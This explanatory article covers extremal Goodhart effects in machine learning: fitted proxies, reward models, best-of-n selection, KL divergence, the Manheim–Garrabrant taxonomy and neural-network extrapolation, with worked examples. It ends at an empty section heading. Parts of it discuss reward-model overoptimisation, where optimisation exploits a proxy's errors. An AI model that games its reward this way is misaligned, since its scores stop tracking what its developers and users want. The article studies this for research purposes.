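# Extremal Goodhart effects from limited data and overly simple models in machine learning

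## Proxies, fitted models and Goodhart's law

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when people optimise a proxy that has tracked the quantity they want well in ordinary cases, and push it so far that it stops tracking that quantity. In machine learning, the proxy is often the output of a model fitted to past examples. It may then fail because the examples were too few, or the model too simple, to capture how the two are related at the extremes. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, for a remark he made about British monetary policy in 1975.

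### Goals, proxies and fitting

The goal, G, is the quantity one wants to be high. The proxy, M, is a quantity one can measure or compute, and therefore optimises in place of the goal. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn can use test scores as a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, treat the goal and proxy as functions, G(s) and M(s), that each assign a number to every possible state s of a system. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, knows too little about G(s) to act on it and acts on M(s) instead.

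Some proxies are plain readings, such as a test score or an official statistic. Others are themselves the product of learning. The learner starts from N examples, each pairing a description x with a recorded outcome y, and picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, or parameters. A straight line has two parameters and a large neural network can have billions; a parsimonious model is one with few. Fitting means setting the parameters so that the function's predictions f(x) come close to the recorded outcomes. The commonest recipe, least squares, minimises the average squared error:

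(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The sum includes only the examples, so the fit depends mostly on regions with many examples and not at all on regions with none. The training distribution is the range of cases the examples come from, together with how often each kind of case occurs. Its tail is the rare, extreme part. For example, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains, on average, one case from the top thousandth. A prediction for a case outside the range of the examples is an extrapolation.

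A flexible model can reproduce its own examples almost perfectly by absorbing their accidents, so practitioners hold some examples back and grade the model on those. Where the model has to choose between categories or rank two options, the grade is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen cases that it gets right. Where it predicts a number, a common grade is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean)

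An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the mean every time. If the outcomes have a variance of 100 and the average squared error is 10, R² is 0.9. Both measures are averages, and the held-out cases normally come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### Reward models and surrogates

A reward model is a fitted proxy that scores the outputs of an AI system. Judging how helpful or accurate an answer is requires a person to check it carefully, and a developer cannot pay people to read everything a language model writes during training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022) gives this as the reason for training a model to predict human preferences and optimising its predictions instead of the preferences themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes the reward model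 as a proxy for human preferences.

The data usually consist of comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method that its author revised in September 2026, begins the account of reward modelling with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

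P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M(A) − M(B)))

A one-point lead for answer A corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers it, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to change the language model's parameters so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

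Preference training is now one of several stages. For tasks with checkable answers, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking the answer. They still use preference training for qualities that are hard to specify, such as style. Lambert warns that its reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", so training is prone to optimising it too far.

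A surrogate plays the same part in engineering and science. It is a learned model that replaces a costly experiment or simulation in a search for better designs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods for cases in which no new experiment is possible during the search, with applications that include protein engineering and the design of materials. The basic method has two steps. The researcher first fits a neural network by least squares to a fixed set of designs with measured properties. The search then starts from a design and changes it repeatedly in whatever direction raises the network's prediction fastest:

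x(t+1) = x(t) + η ∇f(x(t))

Here ∇f is the direction of steepest increase and η sets the length of each step. After T steps the researcher takes the last design as the answer. The update uses neither the true objective nor the distance from the measured designs. Kim and colleagues identify prediction beyond the data as the critical difficulty, since the search may exploit the network's errors there. This difficulty comes from the goal itself, which is to find designs better than any on record. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the dataset may cover the region of high values poorly.

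### Selection pressure

How much harm a faulty proxy can do depends on selection pressure, which is how strongly an optimiser favours high values of the proxy M. Manheim and Garrabrant use the simplest version, a threshold. The regulator keeps every state with M(s) ≥ c and discards the rest, so a higher c means more pressure.

The standard simple method for language models is best-of-n. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training and can work well. In WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though OpenAI notes that the 64 attempts also browsed many more websites.

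The number n describes only this one method. A more general measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from where it started. If p(y) is the original probability of output y and q(y) its probability after optimisation, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The divergence uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. It is zero when the distribution of outputs is unchanged and grows as the optimiser concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. For example, a strict threshold that keeps only the top tenth of outputs makes each of them ten times as likely as before, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

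Best-of-n is slightly gentler. Suppose that no two outputs tie, and let u be the rank of an output under the proxy, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random draw u is uniform. The best of n draws falls below a given rank u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting this density into the definition gives log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u). Under the new density that average is −1/n, and hence

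KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 the value is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. The first is below the 2.30 nats of the strict threshold because the best of ten draws is in the top tenth only about 65% of the time. The pressure builds slowly. Once n is large, each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 0.7 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 candidates. Developers who want to optimise harder than that typically use reinforcement learning.

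*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long used as an exact identity, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The system can at most return the good output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the error is small when every output is improbable enough. Long answers from a language model often meet this condition, since two draws are rarely identical word for word, but very short answers may not.

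KL divergence has another limit as a measure of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to make the same progress. A model can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases KL divergence without adding selection, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a good deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using the measure to compare different optimisers, though it works well within one method.

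### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Some disturbance was to be expected after the oil shock, but Goodhart recalled, in a reference entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed worst for precisely the aggregates that the authorities had targeted. Britain had adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart called it troublesome to operate in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of the original paper.

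That paper, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, contains the first reference to the law, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings. Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The entry describes the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

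Goodhart's explanation centred on people who change their behaviour once a target affects them. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, applied this idea to prediction models trained on clean data, where people later alter their own recorded characteristics, at some cost, because a model will be used to judge them. But a proxy can also fail when nobody reacts to it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separated the cases in a post titled *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which David Manheim then helped develop into the 2018 paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates all four effects with height and basketball.

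Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For example, height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not have played as well.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

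Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a person might practise basketball in the hope of growing taller.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents, who learn what the proxy is and manipulate it for their own benefit. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

These effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from its goal to some degree. The regressional and extremal effects require only selection among existing possibilities, with no intervention or opponent, so both can arise when a computer only ranks candidates by a fitted score.

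Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also divided the extremal effect into two kinds. In model insufficiency, people have learned too simple a model of the relation between proxy and goal, while in regime change the relation itself differs in the extreme region. The distinction matters in practice because better learning could, at least in principle, fix model insufficiency. In their conclusion, they list the forms these errors take in machine learning and attribute extremal Goodhart effects to "using limited data and choosing overly parsimonious models". The paper is a classification, and it supports this attribution with a short conceptual argument and no experiment.

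## What counts as a failure of an insufficient model

In model insufficiency, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, the learned relation between proxy and goal is approximately accurate in the observed region and collapses when selection pressure moves away from it. They assume that the true relation is the same inside and outside the observed range. People may miss it because they had too few observations, or because they preferred a simpler measure. The paper's model of this case is

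M = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a state of the system. In regime change, even someone who has learned the correct relation for the observed region goes wrong beyond it:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

For example, let a = 50, x = 0 and y = −30. A candidate with a proxy value of 50 is worth 50, but one with a proxy value of 51 is worth only 21. Someone who had seen only values up to 50 could know the relation perfectly in that range and still lose 29 points by choosing the candidate at 51.

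The formula for model insufficiency is much vaguer. Manheim and Garrabrant do not define G′, and every proxy satisfies the equation if one sets G′ = M − G. If G′ is random noise, the formula describes regressional Goodhart, and if G′ jumps at a threshold, it describes regime change. The surrounding text therefore does the work of the definition. A more exact version is

M(s) = G(s) + e(s)

where the average of e(s)² is small over the training distribution and e(s) grows outside it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also makes the discrepancy explicit. It writes G = M + ξ and follows the average of G among candidates with M > m as m rises. This sorts failures by their outcome, such as whether the goal eventually falls, and leaves open how the discrepancy arose. Anyone who wants to repair the proxy needs to know that too.

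### One test for every case

A failure counts as model insufficiency if it would disappear after fitting a family of functions that includes the true relation to enough data from the region the training distribution covers. If the failure would remain, it is of another kind.

Regressional noise does not count as a failure of an insufficient model. With more data, we can estimate how large the random errors typically are, but we cannot tell which candidates have the large ones, so the highest scores will still be partly due to luck.

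In causal Goodhart, acting on the system changes the relation being modeled. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. Many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. The model may have been perfect for the landscape without windmills, so fitting it better would not have helped.

Adversarial failures usually don't count either, because data collected before opponents react don't show their reaction. But opponents can also exploit a badly fitted model. For example, a spammer might search for messages that a crude filter misclassifies. A better filter would prevent this, so the failure is partly adversarial and partly due to an insufficient model.

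Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* makes similar distinctions. In a learning failure, the model was already wrong when it was learned. In a transfer failure, the model was right but later became outdated. In a non-interference failure, the intervention itself made the model wrong. These roughly correspond to insufficiency, regime change and causal Goodhart, but a transfer failure involves a change over time, while a regime can differ from one region to another without anything having changed.

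### Hard cases

Manheim and Garrabrant classify a faulty wind gauge as a regime change. The gauge reads too low in winds above its design tolerance, so the relation between measured speed and damage changes in severe storms. No amount of data from ordinary winds would show this. If the records included severe storms, a flexible function could fit the higher-than-expected damage at the highest readings. But if the needle stops at its maximum, storms of very different strength produce the same reading, and no function of the reading can distinguish them.

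Their other example of regime change is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects. A formula that uses only height and is fitted near the ground would fail above this layer. But the same physics governs the air within and above it, so a modeller who fitted the equations of air flow to detailed low-altitude measurements might be able to predict the change. The answer to the test therefore depends on how much the right function is allowed to include.

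Garrabrant's truncated normal distribution, from an early version of the taxonomy, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, is harder to classify. Suppose the proxy and goal are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Candidates with proxy value M then have an average goal value of 0.8M, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Without any other limits on the candidates, a higher proxy value would always mean a higher expected goal value, and the only shortfall would be regressional.

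Now suppose that only points inside a circle of radius 5 are possible, so that G² + M² < 25. This excludes about one point in 5,000 and hardly affects the correlation. But the goal G must now be less than √(25 − M²), and this limit falls as the proxy M rises.

| Proxy value M | Straight-line prediction 0.8M | Highest possible G | Actual average of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
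| 3.65 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 2.71 |
| 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 4.50 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 4.90 | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The average goal value peaks near M = 3.65 and falls to zero at the edge of the circle. Random sampling reaches the worst part slowly because only about one draw in 135 million has a proxy value above 4.5. An optimiser that constructs candidates, such as gradient ascent, could get there much sooner.

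The failure passes the test if the modeller has billions of samples and a flexible curve, because they could then see the peak and aim for it. It doesn't pass with a sample of ordinary size, because the points all lie well inside the circle. Even a modeller who knew that the boundary was a circle could infer only that its radius is greater than any point's distance from the centre. The failure is therefore model insufficiency if the original region means everything the distribution can produce, and regime change if it means only the part that a realistic sample covers.

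The human taste for sugar involves both an insufficient model and a regime change. Natural selection shaped it when sugar was scarce and sweeter food was generally more nourishing. People now produce sugar in quantity, and many eat enough to harm their health. The regime change is that refined sugar lacks the other nutrients in fruit. But large amounts of sugar would presumably have harmed early humans too, and a taste that levelled off would have served their descendants better. Experience with small amounts could have produced such a taste if the benefit of sugar flattens gradually, because small amounts would then provide some evidence of the flattening. They would provide no evidence of a harm that begins only past a threshold.

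A reward model that has learned "longer is better" can also fail in two ways. Detailed answers are often better than brief ones, and the comparisons may include few extremely long answers, so a model that adds a fixed bonus for every word will overrate padding. If the comparisons contain enough evidence that the benefit levels off, a function that can level off would learn this, so the failure comes from an insufficient model. But the raters may also be biased. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length systematically confounds human preference judgments and that reinforcement learning amplifies even a slight skew in the data. If raters reward padding, more comparisons from them will only make the model reproduce their bias more exactly. This failure doesn't pass the test, because the recorded preferences differ from the goal even in the original region.

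A proxy can also be too simple because it leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes this from using a simpler formula, such as an unweighted sum in place of a weighted one. In its example, the goal is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Optimising the proxy from x = y = 3 leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the goal falls from 6 to 4.25. A model that included y would avoid this, so the omission looks like a case of an insufficient model. But if x and y had always been equal in the observed cases, 2x and x + y would have fitted them equally well, and the data could not have shown that y mattered.

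### Where the line blurs

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculated how much data it takes to tell two candidate functions apart. Suppose that the functions differ by ε on average (as a root mean square) over the training region, and that a modeller has n examples with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Then no method of choosing between them, including cross-validation, can be right in both cases with a probability above

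Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the functions coincide in the training region, ε is zero and the limit is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

The main example is the sine function between −π and π and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates it. The two never differ by more than 0.007 in this range, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is about 796. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 examples spread evenly over the range, the chance of picking the correct function is at most 59% by the formula. Raising that limit to 98% takes about 76,000 examples, even for a modeller who already knows that one of these two functions is correct.

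The choice of function matters as much as the amount of data. Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict sin x from x, using noise-free data between −π and π. Between π and 3π, its average error was 156% of the sine's average size. When the same kind of network received sin x and cos x as inputs, the error fell to 0.3%, although both networks fitted their training data equally well. The experiment shows that a failure in the tail can disappear without additional data, but it offers no general way to find the right function, because the new inputs already contained the answer.

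How much data is enough thus depends on (σ/ε)², which grows without limit as the difference between the candidates shrinks. Model insufficiency therefore shades into regime change. For example, one can replace the sudden drop of 30 points at M = 50 with a steep but smooth curve:

G = M − 30 / (1 + e^−2(M − 50))

Strictly speaking, this failure comes from an insufficient model, because a single function now covers both regions. In practice it is a regime change, because the curve differs from the straight line G = M by less than a ten-millionth for proxy values up to 40. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a modeller with data only from that range would need more than 100 trillion examples to detect the difference.

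Some assumptions about the true function put every case in the same category, either insufficient model or regime change. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, assumes that the function is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Analytic functions that agree throughout one interval agree everywhere on a connected domain. Under this assumption, perfect data from the original region would determine the tail, so there would be no regime changes. By contrast, McCormick (2026), in *Position*, considers data that occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A rich class of functions then contains many that match the data and disagree elsewhere. More data of the same kind can't show which one is correct unless the modeller adds constraints. If one assumes nothing further, any failure outside the data counts as a regime change.

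Manheim and Garrabrant classify nonlinear effects inconsistently. Their machine-learning example of an insufficient model is a polynomial without its higher-order terms, which are nonlinear. But in a later passage, on causes that a regulator has ignored, they classify a nonlinear contribution as a regime change. A more useful test is whether the nonlinearity is detectable in the available data. If it is, the model was insufficient, and if not, the modeller effectively faces a regime change. The classification can therefore differ between two data sets about the same system.

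### Overfitting and underfitting

Before the joint 2018 paper, Garrabrant counted many failures from overfitting as extremal Goodhart. The paper instead uses the opposite fault, underfitting, as its machine-learning example. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training data, while an underfitted one is too simple to represent the true relation.

A model that is too flexible for its data can cause an extremal failure, and so can one that is too simple. Suppose the goal equals x exactly, and someone measures it at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with errors of +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. A fourth-degree polynomial can pass through all five measurements. It stays within 0.2 of the truth between 0 and 4, but it is wrong by 3.1 at x = 5 and by 12.9 at x = 6, where it predicts 18.9 instead of 6. If the errors had had the opposite signs, it would have predicted −6.9 at x = 6. A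 straight line would have done far better here, but if the true relation were gently curved, a straight line would fail in the tail because it is too simple to follow the curve.

The test covers both faults because it requires the right function and enough data. With enough examples, the measurement errors average out and the polynomial comes close to the straight line. But if the relation is curved, a straight line won't fit it however many examples there are, and a richer function is needed. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for both faults in their general definition, which mentions too few observations as well as a preference for simplicity.

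Not every overfitted model qualifies, though, because the definition requires the learned relation to be approximately accurate in the original region. A model that already does badly on held-out examples does not meet this condition. Overfitting can also produce a regressional failure, when an optimiser chooses among ordinary candidates and favours those whose scores happen to contain the largest fitted errors. Garrabrant's claim is therefore right for overfitted models that predict well within their range and very badly outside it.

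A small data set makes it hard to avoid both faults at once. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that where data are scarce and the rules change over time, as in medicine and finance, fitting fine structure improves accuracy on familiar cases but makes a model less robust. This is a good reason to choose a simple model, but that choice can cause a different extremal failure if the structure left out matters in the tail.

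### Bayesian corrections and realizability

An obvious response is to consider many possible functions and weight each by its probability given the data. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how well this can work against noise. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that each record is 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. A candidate recorded at 11 almost certainly has a true value of 1, and one recorded at −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2. A Bayesian who knows how the errors arise would therefore pick the second candidate, even though the first has the higher record.

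The correction is trustworthy only if the learner gave the process that actually generates the observations a nonzero probability from the start, a condition called realizability. Without it, beliefs may oscillate forever, stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and estimates of something as simple as a mean may be arbitrarily bad. Even without realizability, if a learner gives a hypothesis h a starting probability of π(h), the learner's total prediction loss, measured in nats, exceeds that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). For a starting probability of one in a thousand, this bound is 6.9 nats. But the guarantee covers only predictions of observations that actually arrive, not the value of a candidate that nobody has tried.

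Demski and Garrabrant compare the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and they consider realizability an even greater concern in the extremal case. An optimiser searches for proposals that look good under a particular set of beliefs, so it tends to find the places where those beliefs are wrong. A modeller who considers only straight lines may become nearly certain of the slope but still be unable to represent a bend.

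Demski later withdrew part of the argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and concluded that Bayesian reasoning does not fully overcome even the regressional effect. Calibration helps with that effect. Estimates are calibrated if systematically moving them up or down would not improve them. A learner becomes calibrated through experience with many similar estimates, so extreme values that it has rarely seen remain a problem.

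Including the true goal function in the model may not be enough either. Suppose a modeller gives the true function a probability of 30% and a rival 70%. Option A scores 10 on both functions, while option B scores 0 on the true one and 15 on the rival. The expected values are 10 for A and 10.5 for B, so the modeller chooses B, which scores 0 on the true function. Demski points out that the true function is guaranteed some influence on the result only if its probability is above one half.

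Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal to defeat Goodhart's law with Bayesian uncertainty had prompted the post, replied that this holds only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing something essential lowers the score steeply, for example to −100 for option B, then B's expected value drops to −19.5 and the modeller chooses A. Armstrong accepted that the modeller has to supply this information, which requires knowing something about the tail in advance.

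## How a formula that is too simple fails in the tail

In the underfitted polynomial that Manheim and Garrabrant use as their example, the missing higher-order terms are small in the observed region but matter where selection leads. One variable and one missing term are enough to show how this works. Suppose each candidate has a single feature x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the goal is

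G(x) = x − 0.05x³

More of the feature is better at first, but the cubic term grows faster than the linear one and eventually outweighs it.

### A straight line through a curve

Give the modeller unlimited data without any measurement error, so that nothing can go wrong except the choice of formula. The modeller fits a straight line by least squares. Its slope is the average of x·G(x) divided by the average of x². For a standard normal variable, x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3, so the slope is 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85. The intercept is zero, and the proxy is

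M(x) = 0.85x

This line has a mean squared error of 0.015, and the goal has a variance of 0.7375. R² is therefore 1 − 0.015/0.7375, or about 0.98, which most modellers would consider a good fit.

The line is slightly too low for x between 0 and 1.73, and too high beyond that. The goal reaches its maximum of 1.72 at x = 2.58 and falls back to zero at x = 4.47, where the line predicts 3.80. Values of x this large barely affect the fit, because only about one draw in 200 is above 2.58 and about one in 260,000 is above 4.47.

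Best-of-n selection still reaches the tail. The table gives the values of the proxy and the goal at the expected maximum of n draws, which represents the typical winner.

| Candidates n | Expected highest x | Proxy 0.85x | Goal G(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.13 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.76 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.13 | −0.89 |

With ten candidates the proxy even understates the goal a little. The goal peaks at around 125 candidates, and after that every further increase in n makes the winner worse while its score continues to rise. The best of a million is worse than a candidate picked at random, whose goal value averages zero. (Actual winners vary around the expected maximum, and the goal curve bends downward there, so their average goal value is lower than the last column by up to 0.1.)

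The data contain no noise, so this is not regressional Goodhart. More data would not help, because 0.85x is already the best straight-line fit. Adding a squared term would not help either, because its best coefficient here is zero. Only a cubic term fixes the proxy, and it is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

### The same example in nats

Best-of-n is only one optimiser. For a given KL divergence K from the original distribution, the highest possible average of the proxy comes from multiplying the original density by e^(λx) and rescaling, with λ as large as K allows. A standard normal density is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and

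e^(−x²/2) · e^(λx) ∝ e^(−(x − λ)²/2)

The result is the same bell curve with its mean moved from 0 to m = λ. The divergence between the two curves is m²/2, so that

m = √(2K)

After the shift the proxy averages 0.85m. Since x³ now averages m³ + 3m, the goal averages m − 0.05(m³ + 3m), or

average G = 0.85m − 0.05m³

For a very small shift, the second term is negligible and the goal rises as fast as the proxy, so early progress doesn't reveal the later decline. The average goal value peaks at 1.35 when m = 2.38 (about 2.8 nats), where the proxy averages 2.02. By m = 4.12 (8.5 nats), the average goal value has fallen back to zero, while the proxy average has risen to 3.50.

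A more efficient optimiser can reduce the goal more at the same divergence. At 5.91 nats, the divergence of best-of-1,000, the optimal shift reaches an average proxy value of 2.92, compared with 2.76 for best-of-1,000, but its average goal value is only 0.89, compared with about 1.48. The shifted curve is as wide as the original, so much of it lies far out, where the goal falls steeply, while the samples that best-of-1,000 selects cluster much more tightly. Researchers have also measured rises and falls with real reward models, though those curves have different shapes.

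### Why the omitted terms take over

The cubic is a special case of Taylor's theorem. A function with enough derivatives equals a polynomial of degree p around a point a, plus a remainder:

f(x) = f(a) + f′(a)(x − a) + … + f⁽ᵖ⁾(a)(x − a)ᵖ/p! + R(x)

R(x) = f⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(x − a)ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1)!

Here ξ is some point between a and x. In the example, with a = 0 and p = 2, the third derivative is −0.3 everywhere, so the remainder is −0.3x³/6 = −0.05x³. Its size relative to the linear term is 0.05x², which is 1% at x = 0.5, 5% at x = 1, 20% at x = 2 and 80% at x = 4. Each doubling of the distance doubles the linear term and multiplies the remainder by eight.

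Unlike a Taylor polynomial, a least-squares line averages over the whole training distribution, so its slope is 0.85 rather than 1, the true slope at the origin. But its error, 0.05x³ − 0.15x, contains the same cubic term as the Taylor polynomial's error, and that term dominates far from the data.

Bounding the error with Taylor's theorem requires a bound on the next derivative everywhere between a and x, including where there is no data. In the example, the third derivative is constant, so knowing it near zero would be enough, but in general it may change in the tail. A bound on the size of the error also doesn't show whether the error is harmful. If the cubic term were +0.05x³ instead of −0.05x³, a straight line would underestimate the extreme candidates, and choosing the highest-scoring one would work out better than predicted.

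Adding terms to a polynomial can widen the region where it is accurate, but can also make its error grow faster outside that region, as happens with the degree-9 Taylor polynomial for sine. The full series has very large terms there that cancel each other, and cutting the series off leaves the last term with nothing to cancel it.

The choice of terms in a formula may matter more than their number. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues compared the power law x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). The two functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, and between those points their root-mean-square difference is only 7.5% of the size of x². At x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. When fitted to noisy data from x² between 1 and 2, a straight line relating log y to log x had an average error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while a straight line relating log y to x had an average error of more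 than 9,999%. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers. A neural network with far more had an error of 85%.

### What counts as simple in a large network

A straight line is obviously simple, but "overly parsimonious" seems an odd description of a reward model, which can have billions of parameters. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) separates two meanings of parsimony. A model may have few meaningful components, such as variables or causes, or it may be inflexible and able to fit only a narrow range of patterns. The paper calls a model misspecified if it cannot capture the process behind the data, whatever the training data and fitting procedure. By this definition, the straight line is misspecified for the cubic, but a large enough neural network is not, because it can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one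 likes.

Training picks one of the many functions that fit the data, and that function can be very simple in places without data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish the simplicity of a class of models from that of an individual fitted model. By a theorem for classification, a class guarantees a small gap between the error on a large enough training sample and the error on new cases if and only if its capacity is finite. Capacity is roughly the ability of the class to fit any sample, and the guarantee is stronger when capacity is lower.

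The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Selection changes the distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies. Straight lines are among the simplest model classes, and consistent with the theorem, the line's R² on fresh draws from the original distribution is 0.98, the same as on the training data. Yet the candidate it scores highest out of a million is worse than a random one.

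### Straight continuation

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The resulting function consists of flat pieces joined at bends. With enough pieces it can follow almost any curve, and training puts the bends where they reduce the error on the examples. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on curved functions and then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The R² was always above 0.99.

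Any ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as soon as the data end. They also proved a version of this for two-layer networks: along any ray from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, an idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime, but their experiments showed the same pattern in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

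Networks of this kind therefore failed to extrapolate a quadratic function, a sum of cosines and a sum of square roots. They did extrapolate linear functions if the training data covered every direction from the origin. Even for linear functions, the errors were much larger when one input never varied in the training data or some inputs took only negative values.

In the cubic example, the outcome would depend on where the network's good fit ends. Suppose the network follows the goal exactly up to some point and then continues in a straight line. If that point is x = 2, the slope there is +0.4, and the prediction at x = 4.86 is about 2.7, while the true value is −0.89. A search would go as far out as it could, just as with the fitted line. The network's millions of parameters make no difference here, because the function it has learned is a straight line beyond x = 2. If the good fit extends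 to x = 3, the slope there is −0.35. The prediction at 4.86 is then 1.0, which is still far too high, but a search for the highest prediction would stop near the true peak at 2.58.

Later work mostly confirms this behaviour. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) again found that ordinary ReLU networks cannot extrapolate polynomials of degree above one. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to combine several kinds of unit in one network so that training can select those that suit the task. Xu and colleagues had already found that units resembling the target function help. Units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well in a two-layer network but not in a four-layer one, because stacked squares produce higher powers.

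Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proves an exception to straight-line extrapolation. If all the training data lie extremely far from the origin in one direction, an idealised two-layer ReLU network extrapolates quadratically near the origin. The straight-line result therefore applies to movement outwards from the origin, not to every way of leaving the training data. Few practical searches are likely to resemble Kim's case.

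Real networks also extrapolate differently from one training run to the next. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a single network on the same data from 1,000 random starting points and tested it outside the training range. The root-mean-square error ranged from about 29 to 185 across runs. A developer who trains a proxy once gets one of these extrapolations more or less by chance.

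### Levelling off

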